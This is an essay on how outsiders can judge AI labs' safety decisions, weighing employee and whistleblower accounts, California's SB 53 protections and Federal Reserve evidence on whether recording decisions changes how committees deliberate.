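A reader can't tell what those judgment calls were. They may have been minor matters of tone, and METR deserves credit for choosing to mention them. The pressure would probably be stronger in a study of decisions, because an unflattering finding would be about named executives, some of whom may decide whether METR is invited back. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make it harder for a lab to exclude outsiders entirely, although a lab that can choose its auditor could still replace one it dislikes.

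## How reliable are employees as a source on real decisions?

Employees are present at meetings that a small team of evaluators can't cover. Current and former staff supplied much of the public evidence about real decisions, including Mira Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo and the open letter from the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. They know things that nobody wrote down, but they see only part of the company, and many have money or a reputation at stake.

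### How accounts reach the public

| Channel | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | What a named witness saw or heard, tested by opposing lawyers | Lawyers choose the questions, and witnesses may speak years later with a stake in one side |
| Open letters | That several named people support a complaint | Joint drafting can remove detail, and people sign for different reasons |
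| Leaks to reporters | Specific events, sometimes within days and with documents | Readers can't judge the source's position or motives |
| Confidential interviews | What worries people who still work at a lab | The interviewer picks the quotations, and nobody else can check them |
| Staff surveys | How common a view or experience is | People who answer may differ from people who don't |
| Reports to regulators | Claims that an agency may be able to investigate | The public may never see them, and rewards can affect who reports and when |

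Sworn testimony has an advantage as a source because lying under oath is a crime and cross-examination can expose how little a witness knows first-hand. But courts hear only what bears on a lawsuit. There is sworn evidence about GPT-4 Turbo because Musk sued OpenAI, and almost none about ordinary releases.

The number of names on an open letter can mislead, because employees may sign for reasons their signatures don't reveal. Rosie Campbell, for example, signed the 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman partly out of distrust of Microsoft. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reported in October that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined campaigns to influence policy. Employees who campaign for a law have a reason to choose examples that support it.

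Leaks are often more specific. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, collected 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists, mostly between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Their account could be accurate but incomplete, since a tester knows their own deadline but may not know what other teams checked. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

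Hindsight affects employees' accounts in every channel. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged that ending more likely than people who hadn't been told it, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. An employee who had a vague worry before the Hugging Face break-in may now sincerely remember a clear warning.

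### Who speaks

Companies sometimes suggest that critics are disgruntled or want money. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found only limited support for this in 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries. Because whistleblowers benefit from looking selfless, the researchers compared several accounts of each person's motives. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, while money played a part in 27% of cases. At least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing.

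These figures do not show how often insiders are right, because the lists contain people who succeeded and became well known. Somebody who raised a false alarm would rarely appear on one. AIWI's collection has the same weakness. AIWI reports that all six of the named whistleblowers in it brought about some change at their company, but it chose the collection's 22 cases from more than 70.

Rewards can also affect the timing of reports. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, describes a US Justice Department scheme that rewards people only for reporting misconduct the department doesn't already know about. Employees therefore have a reason to go to the government before they tell their employer. Most people probably still try their employer first. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites figures from the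 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that three quarters of the people it rewarded had done so.

### Surveys and interviews of staff

The best-known interviews with lab employees are now old. For a 2024 report to the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person described their lab's approach to safety as lax, and another said their lab could not contain the kind of system it expected to build soon. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported that Gladstone named neither the speakers nor their employers, so readers can't tell whether the complaints came from one lab or several.

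Many of those people stayed anonymous because they expected to lose their influence over decisions if they went public. If that is typical, the employees who know most about current decisions are among the least likely to speak publicly.

Academic research is extensive but mostly relies on work as disclosed, meaning what people say about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working on AI in companies of all kinds. It found that staff had become more aware of the risks and companies had made responsible AI work more routine, but training was limited and support from employers uneven. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks about it as they go.

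The alarming results of a recent survey deserve little weight. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity. The survey came from a marketing agency, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than staff at the leading labs. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who didn't challenge an exaggerated sales claim would be counted.

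AIWI's own survey, developed with Coventry University, is better targeted. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A five-minute core survey and a ten-minute extension cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. AIWI plans to publish a report.

The survey has to protect people's identities while confirming that they work at a lab. AIWI says it does not track IP addresses, and it screens out impostors partly with trivia that only insiders would know. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which should make them feel safer but will make it hard to tell whether one lab supplied most of the answers.

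Employee surveys can mislead when people with concerns respond at a different rate from everyone else. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees have a serious concern. If 40% of those 100 answer a survey but only 10% of the other 900 do, 40 of the 130 responses, or 31%, will come from worried employees, although the true figure is 10%. If the worried employees are afraid and only 2% of them answer, while the others' response rate stays the same, the result will be 2 out of 92, or about 2%. To tell which way a survey errs, readers need to know the response rate and preferably something about the people who didn't answer.

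### What keeps people quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned. The terms covered even criticism based on public facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the terms and removed them from its standard paperwork. It also told former employees that it was releasing them from the terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

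According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, more than 500 former employees had been bound by such terms. Their silence before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from raising concerns. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

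Ordinary confidentiality duties still bind employees after a non-disparagement clause ends, and employees may not know how far those duties extend. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may withhold information even from a reviewer their company invited, because they fear breaching a contract. It recommends that management tell staff exactly what they may share, which is close to what the dismissed researchers asked of OpenAI.

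Some employees also doubt their company's internal channels. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies* did not know the procedures well and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which would be very hard to prove. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for routing reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

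Dismissals add to the fear, whatever the reasons for them. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) reported two in 2024, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove in such cases, and that this discourages everyone who remains.

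Staying anonymous is also getting harder. According to one of AIWI's cases, OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, emails and documents, then used it to work out who could have seen the leaked information in news stories.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives employees two kinds of protection, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out in detail.

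Any employee may report a suspected violation of the law to the government or a manager without retaliation. This includes violations of SB 53, such as a large developer making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or not following its published framework. An employee can therefore report a lab for skipping a safety step that its framework requires, if they have reasonable cause to believe it did so.

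A smaller group, called covered employees, may also report a danger that breaks no law. The Act defines them as people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition might cover only a few members of a safety team or, read broadly, anyone working on information security. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues who have the power to investigate.

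The danger must involve a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

A great deal falls outside these provisions:

- Contractors, who often do safety testing, and outside evaluators such as METR
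- Disclosures to journalists or the public
- Lawful dangers below the threshold, or harms spread over several incidents
- Cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large

An earlier draft of SB 53, California's AI safety law, included contractors in its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* says contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* objects that the law leaves an ill-defined group of employees to report danger at the risk of their careers.

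The frameworks also limit what counts as a violation. OpenAI's chief executive is allowed to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so an employee who reported only that this had happened would probably not be reporting a breach. To be legally protected, they would need to be a covered employee with reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and inform the board every quarter. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause, so someone who reported an honest hunch could be unprotected if their name got out. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages. The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public-records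 requests, which may encourage people to come forward but may also prevent outsiders from learning anything from the reports.

A federal bill introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 two senators proposed a version that also covered contractors.

### Why companies want confidentiality

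AI companies have good reason to keep some things secret. A rival could save months by learning how a lab trains its models, and a criminal could use the details of a weak safeguard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which supported clearer ways to report problems, accepted that these interests have to be managed. The Information reported that AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have opposed bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might get out.

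Confidentiality can make internal discussion more honest. If people expect a colleague to leak what they say, they may keep their doubts to themselves or hold smaller meetings. An employee who sees one alarming test may not know that another team has dealt with the problem.

These arguments are much stronger against publication than against a private report to an official. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The fact that a review was late or that nobody read it is usually not a trade secret. A lab could let staff discuss such facts with regulators and evaluators while forbidding them to share code or attack methods.

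### How to weigh an account

Employees are usually more reliable about what they saw than about what others told them or what they inferred about other people's motives. An account of an important decision deserves more trust if an independent witness or a document from the time supports it, or if giving it hurt the employee's own interests.

Witnesses are independent only if they learned of the event separately. Most accounts of the GPT-4 Turbo episode trace back to Murati, so they do little to corroborate one another. News reports can also share a source. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* repeated the Financial Times' story, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

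Documents written at the time are not affected by hindsight, so they can be used to check what people say later. In May 2024 Altman said he had not known that OpenAI could cancel former employees' equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to do so. The documents establish that the company had this power, but not that Altman knew about it, since he may have signed them without reading them.

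American courts sometimes accept a second-hand statement if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Sutskever's admission that he had not checked parts of his own memo is easy to believe for that reason. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong about risk. Three of AIWI's six named whistleblowers later founded organisations working on AI accountability, so criticism that once harmed them may now help their work.

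If both an independent witness and a document from the time support an account, readers can generally rely on it for what happened, though not always for why. If only one of these supports it, they should treat it as one person's version, and give it more weight if that person had something to lose by telling it. An anonymous claim with no support is still worth following up. For example, insiders said OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models, and an auditor can check this by comparing the version number in the test logs with that of the released model.

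## Would requiring more decisions to be recorded close the gap?

An auditor can compare version numbers only if the lab kept them, so an obvious remedy for the gap between procedure and practice is to make labs record more of their decisions. Two older remedies are to make people follow the procedure and to rewrite the procedure to match good practice.

### Enforce, rewrite or record

Enforcement makes sense if the procedure is sound and people skip it because it is inconvenient or because nobody checks. A lab could train staff, punish breaches, or use software that blocks a release until someone uploads the test report. Checks helped make the pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Enforcement works less well when the rule doesn't suit the work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites Meyer and Rowan's argument that more rigid rules can widen the gap, presumably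 because staff who can't follow a rule will find ways to look as if they did.

Rewriting a procedure to match practice assumes that experienced staff know something its writers didn't. For example, a hospital could write into its rules that a colleague may read the record aloud from the doorway of an isolation room. An auditor could then tell a breach from normal practice again. OpenAI's new escalation rules are partly a rewrite of this kind. The danger is that an organisation writes its own drift into the rules, much as NASA widened the range of O-ring damage it considered acceptable.

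Recording decisions can help whether or not the procedure is right. The lab would keep minutes, name the person who decided, note who disagreed, and write down the reasons before anyone knew how the decision would turn out. Reasons written that early aren't distorted by hindsight, so people can learn from them later.

Economists who study careers predict that such records would also change the decisions themselves. People tend to prepare better when others can see how well they perform, which economists call the discipline effect. But people who are unsure of their own ability may also conform to the group to avoid being the only one who got it wrong. Theory alone can't show which effect is stronger.

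### The Federal Reserve's hidden transcripts

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States. Its 19 seats are for seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional reserve banks. All take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time.

From the 1970s, Federal Reserve staff taped policy meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing out nearly every word and filing a copy. Most members learned about these transcripts in October 1993, when Henry B. Gonzalez, a member of Congress, was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. Members expected it to do the same with new ones, and it later did. The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned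 Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Researchers could therefore compare meetings where members thought their words were private with later ones where they expected the public to read them. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, did this for 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Meade had noted from the transcripts whether each member accepted the interest rate Greenspan proposed or wanted a higher or lower one. Members voiced less disagreement with him in the later meetings.

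Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give counts from the same data, leaving out 1993. Voting members disagreed aloud in 48 of 325 recorded opinions from 1989 to 1992 (15%) and in 27 of 320 from 1994 to 1997 (8%). Formal votes against the chairman's proposal fell from 35 to 13. Meade and Stasavage wrote on VoxEU, an economics website, that members often interrupted and spoke off the cuff before 1993, but later relied more on prepared statements.

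Two other researchers, Gardner and Woolley, were not convinced. In LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017), they objected that disagreement had already been low and fell only slightly. New members with moderate views had also joined, and Greenspan might have worked harder to get agreement. Either could have reduced dissent even if no one feared the transcripts.

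### Better preparation and less debate

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) studied how members spoke as well as whether they disagreed. It compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, using the members who were serving when it happened. It also separated the part of each meeting in which members reported on the economy, after weeks of preparation, from the part in which Greenspan proposed a policy and the rest responded.

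| Average per member | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up about 10% (weak evidence) | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers cited | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members came with more data and made longer speeches, but they questioned one another less when discussing interest rates. Some of this may have had other causes. The economy changed during those years, and after 1993 the Fed lightly edited the transcripts, which may have removed short interruptions.

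Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have more of their reputation left to build, so publication should affect them most. The estimates show how much more a member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience at the Fed, as a share of the earlier average for all members.

In the discussion of the economy, newer members' use of numbers rose by an extra 48% and they raised a wider range of subjects, which looks like better preparation. In the discussion of interest rates, newer members cut back more on statements (by 34%) and questions (by 52%), and kept to a narrower range of subjects. The subjects they chose also looked less like those of someone about to dissent, but this effect was small, at 3.5%. When the researchers used Meade's direct record of who disagreed, they found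 no statistically significant difference between newer and more experienced members. The evidence that newer members took less part in the debate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hid their disagreement.

As a check, Hansen and colleagues pretended that the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost none of these effects.

To weigh preparation against conformity, the researchers measured whether colleagues later discussed the subjects a member had raised. By this measure newer members became more influential, including with Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that preparation probably helped at least as much as conformity hurt. They did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. The measure is less reliable from one meeting to the next, because a member who sticks to the group's usual subjects will also tend to match what the group discusses next time.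 This is less of a problem within a single meeting, where newer members gained influence while raising more varied subjects.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate the quality of the advice itself. They fitted a model of the committee to its deliberations from 1970 to 2008. In the model, publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy in recessions and less likely to do so in booms, with a gain overall. The main reason was that members held back their policy leanings to look competent and unbiased. The result depends on assumptions about what each member knew and wanted, which nobody can observe directly, but it is a reason not to treat less dissent as proof of worse decisions.

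### Where the frank talk went

Greenspan had also predicted that members would start talking one to one before meetings and then just announce what they had agreed. Swank and colleagues explain why this might happen. Outsiders expect able people to reach the same answer, so a committee that wants to look able has a reason to hide its disagreements. If the public can read the record of the formal meeting, members can argue in private beforehand. When only some members join the private talk, the decision may be worse than under full secrecy, because it draws on less information.

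Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described private talks of this kind. At first Greenspan visited the governors individually before each FOMC meeting. Later he shared his views the day before, at a meeting of the governors that the regional presidents did not take part in. Meyer called it "a much truer give-and-take" than the formal FOMC meeting.

Voiced dissent fell from 17 cases to 5 among governors, but only from 31 to 22 among presidents. That fits the idea that governors had moved their arguments elsewhere, although new governors had also joined. Meyer's account does not establish that the private talks began because of the transcripts. The talks also cannot explain everything, since Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left the governors out.

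### What carries over to a release meeting

The most important difference is that the Fed was already recording its meetings before 1993, and members then began to expect the public to read their words. These studies therefore test the effect of publication rather than record-keeping. If only a lab's board and an auditor could read the minutes, members of a safety group might conform less than the Fed's members did, but they might also prepare less.

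The committee's dependence on a strong leader does carry over to AI labs. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025), a summary of research on the transcripts, describes wide disagreement behind a united front and a chair with unique power over the outcome. A chief executive probably has more power over a lab's safety group. The Fed's chair cannot simply dismiss the other members, and governors can serve terms of up to 14 years, whereas OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group for a year at a time.

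The Fed's members mainly risked their reputations, but a lab's staff also risk lawsuits. Requiring them to record more decisions might therefore make them more guarded, unless the requirement came with some form of protected reporting.

Private meetings would also be easier to arrange at a lab than at the Fed. A US open-government law forbids the federal bodies it covers from holding unannounced pre-meetings of the whole group, and the Fed follows that law closely although it doesn't have to. No such law applies to a private company's safety group.

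The five-year delay would be too long for AI. By then a lab would probably have replaced the model several times, and the lesson would come too late for most of the decisions it could have improved. A shorter delay would be more useful to outsiders, but would give participants more reason to be careful about what they say.

The preparation effect may also be weaker at a lab. The Fed's committee meets eight times a year to answer much the same question, and its staff send briefings in advance. A lab makes fewer major release decisions, each about a different model, and the last test results may arrive only days before launch.

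The Bank of England has tried to keep the benefit of preparation without losing open debate. Its rate-setting committee met over two days, and members usually argued freely on the first and read out prepared positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. A lab could do something similar, but outsiders would be unable to see which argument changed somebody's mind.

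### Records that people use in their work

Nobody at the Fed's meetings had to write anything extra to produce the transcripts, but most proposals for labs would require staff to write documents. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper published in July 2026, examines when that helps. It draws lessons for AI from disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl. (AUC is a common score of how well a model performs.)

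Kroll and colleagues argue that documents improve safety only when staff use them to do the work. A team might argue over a test plan in a shared document, record there why it changed the plan, and reread the document after an incident. If someone writes the document afterwards to satisfy a requirement, it may be one of many of what they call, borrowing a phrase, "expensive but meaningless rituals". They add that large amounts of irrelevant or wrong paperwork can be worse than none.

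They also distinguish transparency, which means making information available, from traceability, the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to the decision that caused it. Software tools keep a history of every change to the code, but teams keep only informal records, if any, of decisions about what the software should do. A lab may therefore be able to identify exactly which version of a model it released, but not who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

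The argument is plausible and fits the Nimrod safety case, which many people signed and few used. But the paper reviews past accidents and other research, and does not test whether teams that document as they go make safer decisions. It calls the value of documentation tools an empirical question.

Recorded dissent can also become a formality. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the person was only playing a part. They argue that critics need information, protection from retaliation and some real influence over the decision. Adding a box for objections to a release form doesn't give critics any of these.

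They see a better model in how large technology companies keep their websites running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate. Once a service reaches that limit, the company delays new features. Leaders can often overrule the delay, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards.

Requiring decisions to be recorded lets an executive keep the final say but makes it harder to use quietly. The requirement is easier to apply to downtime, which engineers can measure every day and which costs the company money. A lab has no comparable daily measure of the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

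### One release under each remedy

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Friday. Its procedure requires 50 tests of the model's hacking ability and a review by a five-person safety group. By Wednesday staff have run 40 tests, and the score is below the level that would require stronger safeguards. An experienced tester suspects the model would score higher with better tools, but can't prove it.

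The chief executive opens the meeting by saying the results look fine. Three members of the group have doubts, but only one mentions them, and nobody presses the point. The secretary writes, "Tests reviewed, release approved." The lab releases the model on Friday and finishes the last ten tests the following week.

| Remedy | What the lab would change | Record it would leave | How people could evade it |
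|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the procedure | Software blocks the release until staff upload all 50 results | 50 results dated before the release | Rush the last ten tests, or call the model a minor update that needs none |
| Rewrite the procedure | Staff may release after 40 tests if the score is well below the limit and only a few customers get access at first | A form that claims the exception and gives the score | Claim the exception every time, then ask to reduce 40 to 35 |
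| Record the decision | Each member writes down a view before the meeting, and the chief executive signs a reason for the decision before the release | Five separate views, the tester's note and a signed decision | Agree on the phone first and write matching views, or leave the tester out |

Enforcement would address the missing tests but not the tester's suspicion, because the model could score low on all 50 tests if staff used weak tools. A reviewer could look for rushed work by comparing the time and computing power staff used on the last ten tests and on the first 40.

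Under the rewritten procedure, Friday's release might count as permitted discretion instead of a breach. That would be an improvement only if 40 tests are enough, so the lab should finish the other ten anyway and check whether they would have changed any decisions. It should also keep the original rule on file and count how often staff use the exception, because an exception used for nine releases out of ten is effectively the normal procedure.

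Recording members' views would bring out the two doubts that nobody voiced, if members wrote them down before the chief executive spoke. Timing probably matters, because newer members at the Fed took less part in the discussion that Greenspan opened with his own proposal. The tester could write, "40% chance that better tools would push it over the limit," and staff could check that estimate later.

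The chief executive could still release the model on Friday. But the board could read the three doubts on file alongside the signed reason for the release, and see whether the chief executive had addressed them. Knowing this, the chief executive might wait a week for the last ten tests. If the lab borrowed the rule about overrides, releasing the model against the group's advice would also trigger a review, even if nothing went wrong.

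The hardest evasion to detect is members agreeing by phone before they write down their views, because five similar statements could also result from clear evidence. A reviewer could check whether the views became more alike after the lab introduced the rule, and could ask members privately when they first discussed the release. Banning such calls would be unrealistic and would stop useful conversations, such as a junior tester raising a half-formed worry with a colleague.

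A lab could instead leave the discussion unrecorded, as the Bank of England does on the first day, and ask each member for their view before and after it. Anyone who changed their mind would add a sentence explaining why. This would take perhaps half an hour per person, which is reasonable for a few major releases a year but too long for routine alerts, where automatic logs should be enough.

Requiring more decisions to be recorded would not help much if the chief executive had promised the model to a large customer a month before the meeting, because a reviewer would then learn more from the sales emails than from the minutes.
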